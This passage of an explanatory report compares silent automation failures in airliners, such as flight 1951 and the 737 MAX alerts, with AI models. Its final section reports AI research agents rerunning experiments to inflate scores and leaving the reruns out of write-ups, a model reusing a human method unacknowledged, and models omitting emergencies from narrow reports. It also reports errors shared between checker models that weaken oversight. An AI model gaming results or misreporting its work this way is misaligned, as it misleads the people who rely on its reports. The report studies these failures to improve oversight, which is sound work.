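If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and the pilots' main displays show "AOA FAIL" and which side failed. Unlike comparing the two sensors, this method could catch both failing together, but it is probably less likely to catch a small error that still looks like normal flight.

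Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records and say the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found, but Boeing doesn't give the number of failures. If there were 25, the number of stick shaker activations in Boeing's earlier count, the monitors could still miss up to 11% of future failures (at 95% confidence). The miss rate could be higher if the engineers used the same failures to design the monitors.

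The upgrade also includes a switch that turns off the stick shaker. Canada's regulator had asked for the switch because the shaker's noise and vibration make the plane harder to fly. But a pilot could also use it to silence a real stall warning. The US rule on alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, is meant to limit this risk. Manufacturers must provide a way to suppress an alert caused by a fault if it interferes with flying, but pilots must not be able to do this by reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off.

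Most of the fleet isn't required to have these changes yet. A US law passed in December 2022 ties the deadlines to the date the FAA certified the largest model, the MAX 10. According to the FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025), newly built MAX aircraft need the changes starting one year after that date, and no MAX may operate without them after three years. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026), so the deadlines are October 2027 and October 2029, the second almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

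The same law let the FAA certify the MAX 7 and MAX 10 without requiring Boeing to replace their old alerting systems, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. The law also made Boeing pay for the retrofit. The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 in August, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts.

### New software can have new faults

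Every added check is more software, which can have faults of its own. For example, a programming error kept the "AOA DISAGREE" alert from working on most of the first 737 MAX aircraft.

The 737's flight control computers may be another example. In 2012 the FAA ordered a change to their software because of the same altimeter problem as on flight 1951. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) then proposed replacing two versions of the software, P8.0 and P9.0. Pilots had reported that the autopilot sometimes flew down through the glide path and kept descending, with no indication of a fault. This happened when the aircraft descended toward the path at more than 2,000 feet per minute and the crew armed the approach mode late.

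The FAA doesn't say that the altimeter fix caused the new problem, and the two may be unrelated. But the new problem was also silent, and it appeared on the same kind of approach from above that had made the idle thrust on flight 1951 look normal. Engineers who fix a hidden fault need to test the new software well beyond the situation that prompted the fix.

### Alerts that respond to the outcome

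An alert can respond to a fault's effect, such as low speed, rather than to the fault itself. A low-speed alert would have been reliable on flight 1951, where the airspeed reading was correct, but not on flight 447, where the reading was false.

Mumaw and colleagues studied 28 accidents and incidents in which crews lost track of their aircraft's speed or attitude. In 20 of them, the first failure was that the crew never became aware of a hazard. Thirteen of these events had no effective alert for the hazard, and in the other seven the crew didn't notice the alert. Low speed was among the most common hazards. In eight events crews had no effective low-speed alert, and in three they missed a visual-only alert.

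Boeing's early jets had no low-speed alert. In the 1980s, Boeing began adding amber markings to the speed scale on some models. In 1989, the 747-400 became the first to combine the markings with a sound, a light and a text message. When Boeing introduced a new generation of the 737 almost ten years later, it gave the aircraft only the visual alert. A spoken "airspeed low" alert became available as an option in 2010.

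This was legal because the 737 was an update of an existing design, so Boeing could certify it under older rules. Since 2010, the US rule for new designs has required cautions and warnings to reach pilots through at least two senses, such as sight and hearing. But as of 2019, the FAA let manufacturers decide how urgent a low-speed alert should be.

A louder alert doesn't help much if it comes too late. Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777 that crashed while landing in July 2013, had the full alert. Its target speed was 137 knots, but the alert didn't begin until the aircraft had slowed to 114 knots, about 120 feet above the runway. The pilots noticed the alert, but by then they could no longer recover.

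The NASA review suggests an additional alert when an aircraft on approach falls well below its target speed. On flight 1951, the speed fell from the target of 144 knots to about 126 in the first 15 seconds, or 1.2 knots per second. At that rate, an alert set 10 knots below the target would have sounded after about 8 seconds, 16 seconds before the stick shaker. The silent amber box appeared only nine seconds before the stick shaker.

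### Earlier alerts mean more false alarms

Gusts also push an aircraft below its target speed, so an earlier alert will sound more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose 1 approach in 100,000 has a real loss of speed control, and the alert also sounds on 1 normal approach in 1,000. In 100,000 approaches, crews would hear about 100 false alarms and 1 real one, so they might reasonably learn to assume that an alert means a gust.

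A false low-speed alert is easy to check, though, because the pilot only has to see whether the speed is recovering. A false stall warning just after takeoff is much worse, because a pilot who dismisses a real one as false may crash.

Adding alerts one at a time causes a different problem, because the alerts aren't designed to work together. In the early 1980s, Boeing brought the alerts for equipment failures, such as lost hydraulic pressure, together on one central display, but it never did the same for alerts about hazards to the flight path. Pilots still get those through a mixture of voices, tones, lights and markings, and other companies sometimes add more after the aircraft has left the factory. Mumaw and colleagues recommend redesigning the flight-path alerts as a single system.

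Pilots can miss even a loud alert. In five of the 28 events, a ground proximity warning sounded for at least seven seconds while the pilot kept the nose down. The pilots were probably disoriented or concentrating so hard on something else that they didn't take it in. Things had already gone wrong in all 28 events, so they can't show how often such warnings work.

### Showing what the automation has stopped doing

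Sherry and Mauro wanted crews to find out as soon as the automation stopped controlling speed, before any speed was lost. On flight 1951, it stopped 69 seconds before the speed fell below its target.

A display could have shown this despite the bad altimeter, because the autothrottle really was in its landing mode and a display can take the mode directly from the autothrottle. Not everything a pilot needs to know can be shown this way. Mumaw lists seven things an automation display should convey, and the table applies the list to accidents described earlier.

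| What the display should convey | Example | Could it work while the fault is present? |
|---|---|---|
| The automation's state | Flight 1951's autothrottle was in its landing mode | Yes, using the autothrottle's own mode |
| Its current target | It was no longer holding 144 knots | Yes, in the same way |
| What limits its ability to reach the target | Flight 006's autopilot could not move the rudder | Yes, because this is part of the design |
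| Whether it is near a limit | That autopilot had turned the wheel almost as far as it could | Yes, using the wheel's position |
| Whether its data are valid | A height of −8 feet carried the label "normal" | Only with an independent check |
| Whether its behaviour is reasonable | The landing mode engaged at 2,000 feet | Only with another source of height |
| How to intervene | The cutout switches stopped MCAS | Only if the crew can tell that MCAS is acting |

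The first four changes would be relatively easy to add, since the automation already has the information. Checks on the data are harder to add, but they matter most for a shared-cause fault.

In April 2015, Sherry, Mauro and three colleagues reported progress on five proposals. Only one, a redesigned flight mode annunciator, had been through an experiment, in 1998. A display showing that speed control was no longer active was nearly ready for testing, and NASA later tested a version of it. An indicator for advancing the thrust had reached the prototype stage. A "Paranoid Pilot Associate" and a data integrity monitor were still concepts. Judging by its name, the monitor comes closest to addressing false data.

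### NASA's simulator trials

NASA's Langley Research Center ran the trials in a moving simulator with displays like a Boeing 787's. Evans, Kramer and colleagues (2019), in *Usability Evaluation of Indicators of Energy-Related Problems in Commercial Airline Flight Decks*, compared four arrangements:

- the standard display
- the standard display with white X marks on the speed scale whenever the automation wasn't controlling speed
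- a display with symbols for the aircraft's flight path, speed error and acceleration, over a computer-generated view of the terrain
- the same display with a voice that said "airspeed" at 10 knots from the selected speed, and repeated the word if the error grew.

Airline crews flew the simulator, with each pair of pilots from the same airline. In one scenario, the autothrottle silently stopped working as the aircraft descended to enter a holding pattern, while a message about a runway change distracted the crew. In another, the autothrottle failed in cruise as the crew received a message about traffic ahead. The researchers measured how much speed the aircraft lost before the crew noticed.

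| Display | Approximate number of runs | Median speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9 | 25 knots |
| X marks | 17 | 16 knots |
| Flight-path symbols | 5 | 13 knots |
| Flight-path symbols and voice | 14 | 13 knots |

The numbers of runs are estimates based on the questionnaires that both pilots filled in after each flight.

All three new arrangements did better than the standard display, but the trials don't show by how much, because five runs are very few and the displays weren't all tested in the same experiment. The standard display and the X marks were tested in 2018, and the other two arrangements were tested later with a different background display.

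The X marks had mixed results. Some pilots saw them at once and corrected the problem before the aircraft had slowed, but in two runs the crew didn't recognise the loss of speed until the stick shaker activated. *Evaluation of Technology Concepts for Energy, Automation, and System State Awareness* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 13 crews took part in this trial, so the two missed warnings are hard to dismiss. Pilots still gave the X marks top ratings for usability, though several asked for a sound or a brighter colour.

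No run with the flight-path symbols or the voice triggered the stick shaker. Results had the narrowest range with the voice, but the median was the same without it. Evans and colleagues never tested the voice with a standard display, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of the symbols.

Pilots rated their own awareness of the situation lower with the voice than with the symbols alone. The researchers suggest that the pilots corrected the speed before working out why it had fallen. That may be worth accepting near the ground, where a crew can add thrust first and diagnose the fault later. The largest drop in ratings, in the holding scenario, was partly an artefact because those crews also had to deal with blocked airspeed probes.

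One scenario copied flight 1951. At 1,100 feet, a radio altimeter read −8 feet and the autothrottle closed the throttles. This was the most direct test of a shared-cause fault, but the published speed losses are only for the holding and cruise scenarios.

An earlier Langley trial found no clear benefit from synthetic vision, which draws the outside scene as it would look on a clear day. In *Design Considerations for Attitude State Awareness*, Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues tested 12 airline crews with a standard display and three versions of synthetic vision. In one scenario, the autopilot lost part of its roll control during a turn, with no alert. Unless the pilots acted, the aircraft would roll past 45 degrees.

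The time to the first correct roll input didn't differ significantly between displays (p = 0.29). In another scenario, where the autopilot disconnected just before turbulence, the difference was closer to significance (p = 0.07). With only three crews per display, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The pilots clearly preferred the two more detailed versions of synthetic vision and also liked the X marks, so a display's popularity is poor evidence that it helps crews notice a fault.

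### What training can and cannot do

A fault in the aircraft's sensors can't disable a crew's training. But training helps the crew notice a fault only if some accurate cue remains and the pilots have practised noticing faults as well as responding to them. The first officer of flight 1951, who had practised stalls, reacted correctly to the stick shaker but not to the falling speed before it.

If an instructor announces a failure beforehand, pilots practise only the response. Unannounced failures would let them practise detection too, but a given failure can surprise a crew only once. For this reason, Ellis and colleagues gave each crew each main scenario only once, told the pilots the study was about displays, and mixed in similar flights that didn't lead to a loss of control. Airlines could similarly vary the failures and include sessions in which nothing fails. It would be hard to prove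 that this works in service, because real hidden faults are too rare for a comparison of crews with and without the training.

Pilots also need to know what each mode senses and controls. The most useful fact for the crew of flight 1951 would have been that the autothrottle relied on the left altimeter, which a manual could have explained in one sentence. In the earlier Bayesian example, knowing this made the better-informed pilot almost sure of a fault.

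It is hard to choose the sentence in advance, because an airliner has a great many such connections and pilots can't keep all of them in mind. Knowledge isn't always enough either, since the crew of flight 302 found the right switches and still crashed.

Telling pilots to monitor better is the weakest form of training. Checking the speed more often helps, but pilots would have to keep doing it through thousands of flights on which the extra checks reveal nothing. Mumaw and colleagues think manufacturers were slow to add some alerts because they assumed pilots checked speed and bank angle often, an assumption that accidents have shown to be optimistic.

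Pilots also need to respond correctly once they notice a hazard. In nine of the 16 stall or near-stall events in the NASA review, the pilots' main failure was choosing the wrong action. US airlines had until March 2020 to give all their pilots simulator training in recovering from full stalls. Elsewhere, most airline pilots were due to receive training only in preventing them.

The second pilot may need training in when to step in. The captain was flying in 22 of the 23 events in the review where investigators could tell who had the controls, although captains and first officers usually take turns. In three of these 22, the captain had taken over as the situation got worse. First officers may also find it harder to correct captains than the reverse, but the review doesn't establish this.

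## Do AI models hide their own failures in the same way?

AI models sometimes hide their failures in the same way. This happens when the system that makes an error also produces the report, summary or check that a person would use to notice it, and the cause of the error also keeps the error from appearing there. This matters because people now give long tasks to language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) and often judge the work by what the model writes about it.

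Suppose someone asks a model for a program that counts the nights in a hotel stay. A stay from 1 to 10 March is 9 nights, but the model counts both end dates, so the program returns 10. The model writes a test based on the same misunderstanding, so the test expects 10 and the program passes. This pass is like the reading of 21 on the thermostat with the bad sensor. Correcting the misunderstanding would fix both the program and the test, so this is a shared-cause fault.

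An AI model can be wrong without giving a warning and still not be hiding its failure. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a battle, it hasn't removed a warning, because there was none to remove. The kind of automation that *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) warns about, such as MCAS, may stay silent only because it hasn't detected a problem, and a person may still notice the error some other way.

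A crash in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 falls just outside the definition. A driverless car run by Cruise hit the back of a bus with two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to a recall filing published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the car first detected both sections, then the rear one blocked its view of the front one. The software could wrongly infer that the hidden front section was still moving and pulling the rear along, even while the bus was slowing. Cruise's *Why we do AV recalls* adds that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

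The software had relied too much on an inference and too little on what the car could still detect. But anyone watching the road could have seen the bus stopping, so the error didn't hide the danger from people. It would have hidden the danger from, for example, a remote supervisor who saw only the car's predictions.

### Reports that leave out an emergency

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested whether a narrow request makes models omit dangers that they would otherwise report. Four models received 64 written descriptions of medical images. Each description included a lung nodule, which the model had to assess, and an unrelated emergency, such as air trapped around a lung and pressing on the heart.

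When asked for all clinically significant findings, the models mentioned the emergency almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the emergency in 8% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%. The work-up request didn't forbid mentioning other findings. A third instruction did, and all four models then omitted every emergency, but that is weaker evidence of a fault because they were following instructions.

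In roughly 70% to 75% of cases, the two OpenAI models did the nodule work-up properly but left the emergency out of the report. A doctor who read only the report would have had no reason to suspect an omission.

This case fits the parallel only partly, because the model didn't cause the emergency. But if the patient's treatment depends on the report, a single omission both delays the treatment and removes the cue that would have prompted someone to ask for it. That cue is still available if a radiologist also looks at the scan.

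Part of the explanation may be that narrow questions lead to short answers. Replies to a single question about the nodule averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the emergency, while replies to the open request averaged 1,770. When Shin asked three questions about the nodule instead of one, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned the emergency in 88% of cases, but the OpenAI models still never did.

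In a smaller test with 24 of the descriptions, however, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the emergency 96% of the time, even when the instructions forbade it and said that mentioning it would count as a failure. GPT-5 never reported it when asked about the nodule, but only nine pairs of its answers to the narrow and open requests were usable. Newer models have since come out, so these rates may be out of date. The descriptions were also artificial, and language models did the scoring.

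### Write-ups that leave out the reruns

A research experiment offers a closer parallel. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with those of a method that people had recently published, which neither model had seen.

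Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for slower training and left out improvements that didn't come from the method. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives random variation more chances to produce a high score. Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements.

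Suppose a method has no effect, and its scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 1. The best of ten runs will average about 51.5. Readers who think there was only one run will see a gain of 1.5 points, which they could allow for if they knew there were ten.

The reruns inflated the result, and the write-up left out the information a reader needed to notice this. The test doesn't establish that the two problems had the same cause. An agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) could rerun an experiment and still report every run, as Fable 5 partly did.

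The evidence also doesn't establish intent. The models wrote in their working transcripts that the reruns would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The omissions in the write-ups are even weaker evidence of intent, because a summary always leaves something out.

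The researchers discovered the problem because they could read more than the write-ups. They also needed the record of the model's work to see what GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the human method, had done. It built its entry from part of that method without saying so, but the record showed that it had searched the code for the method's name. The test covered only one research problem and a few models, so it can't show how often write-ups are misleading.

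### Can a second model catch the error?

A common remedy is to have another model check the work. In Shin's experiment, GPT-4o mini's narrow reports missed all 24 emergencies, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught every one when asked to look for critical omissions. With only 24 cases, though, Claude's true miss rate could still be as high as about 12% (at 95% confidence).

The second model also raised a false alert in 3 of 24 cases without an emergency. If 20 of 1,000 scans showed an emergency, a checker with that false-alert rate would flag all 20, plus about 122 others, so only about one flag in seven would be real. But the three false alerts were fairly mild, and none described a made-up emergency.

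The check worked because the second model had a broader instruction than the one that caused the omission, and it could read the original description. If it had seen only the finished report, it could not have known about the emergency.

A second model is less useful as a check when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

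Random choice is a low standard for comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two students who had never met might often choose the same one. But when someone uses one model to check another, the checker approves the shared error whether the match comes from similar training or a misleading question.

More accurate models tended to share more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had models grade others by comparing answers with their own. The graders marked shared mistakes as correct, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong when their own answers were incorrect.

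Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models will accept the same false claim. If the first model accepts a share *p*₁ of false claims and the second a share *p*₂, the share that both accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. The table applies the formula to two equally accurate models.

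| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Both accept, out of 1,000 false claims, if each accepts 20% | Both accept, if each accepts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.26 | 82 | 33 |
| 0.36 | 98 | 42 |

The study covered 15 models and five sets of claims. It found an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, measured with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In the 20% column, choosing a checker from another family reduces the shared errors from 98 to 82. Halving both models' error rates instead reduces them to 42.

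The measured benefit of mixing model families was small too. Both models accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another type of probe, mixed pairs did slightly worse. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to measure a particular pair than to assume that two companies' models will make different mistakes.

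β is the share of faults that also disable the alert. When one model checks another, the equivalent is the share of the first model's errors that the checker also accepts. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.26, then out of 1,000 false claims the first model accepts 200, and the checker also accepts about 82 of those. β is therefore 41%, compared with 20% if the errors were independent.

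Gorbett and colleagues also tested a way to find shared errors without knowing the right answers. They gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so there was no contradiction to detect. The position alarm on the *Royal Majesty* had the same weakness, because it compared two positions that were wrong in the same way.

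The models in that study judged fixed claims, and the researchers think errors may be more strongly correlated when one model checks another's writing. Using a different kind of automated judge may not prevent correlated errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a judge built differently. The paper's results don't show why, and some of the apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters.

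### What a human reviewer adds

A person may know things that neither model does, but that helps only if they look beyond the model's report. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several cases in which human review failed. In two incidents in 2003, US Patriot missile systems misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the Patriot friendly-fire incidents that year, the system couldn't fire without human approval, and a person confirmed the wrong target.

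Training was part of the reason. The operators had practised fixed drills more than judgement, and the army's guidance favoured the automatic mode. The operators were also under great time pressure, so the case may have little bearing on an office worker who has hours to check a summary.

But more time doesn't guarantee a better review. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. The system didn't use AI, but the comparison is useful because such software produces the same accounts that people check for mistakes. According to Kahn and colleagues, people accepted the system's errors as correct despite substantial evidence to the contrary.

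Distrusting the machine isn't a safe rule either. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's system had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft.

Shin cites an experiment in which doctors who received inaccurate advice about chest X-rays performed about 40% worse than those who received accurate advice. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI or a colleague made no difference. A doctor reviewing a model's report might therefore do better by examining the scan first, although the model would then save less time.

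### How this differs from a cockpit

The autothrottle on flight 1951 followed a fixed rule with four conditions, which an engineer could read to work out what a false height would do. Language models learn their behaviour from data, and they have no comparable list of conditions that determine when they will leave something out. Researchers have to test a model to estimate how often it does this, and the rate for one model may be a poor guide to the rate for another, as the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 suggests.

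The same model can also respond differently to the same input. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, point out that generative AI output is randomised by design, and that AI systems often lack ways to measure how uncertain an answer is. One good report from a model is therefore weak evidence that its next will be complete.

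But users often have much more time than pilots. The crew of flight 1951 had 24 seconds. Someone reading a model's report may have hours to ask a broader question, run the program on a case with a known answer, or look at the original data. None of this is possible if nobody has kept the data or the record of the model's work. A long task also gives an agent time to build on an early mistake.

Many users have had no training in supervising automation, whereas airline pilots must train and pass regular checks. Kahn and colleagues describe how drivers may learn about a new automated feature from notes that come with a software update and take no test afterwards. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky.

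In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and further checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The update came with a written summary that drivers could choose to read, but no training. The US regulator opened an investigation into the update four months later.
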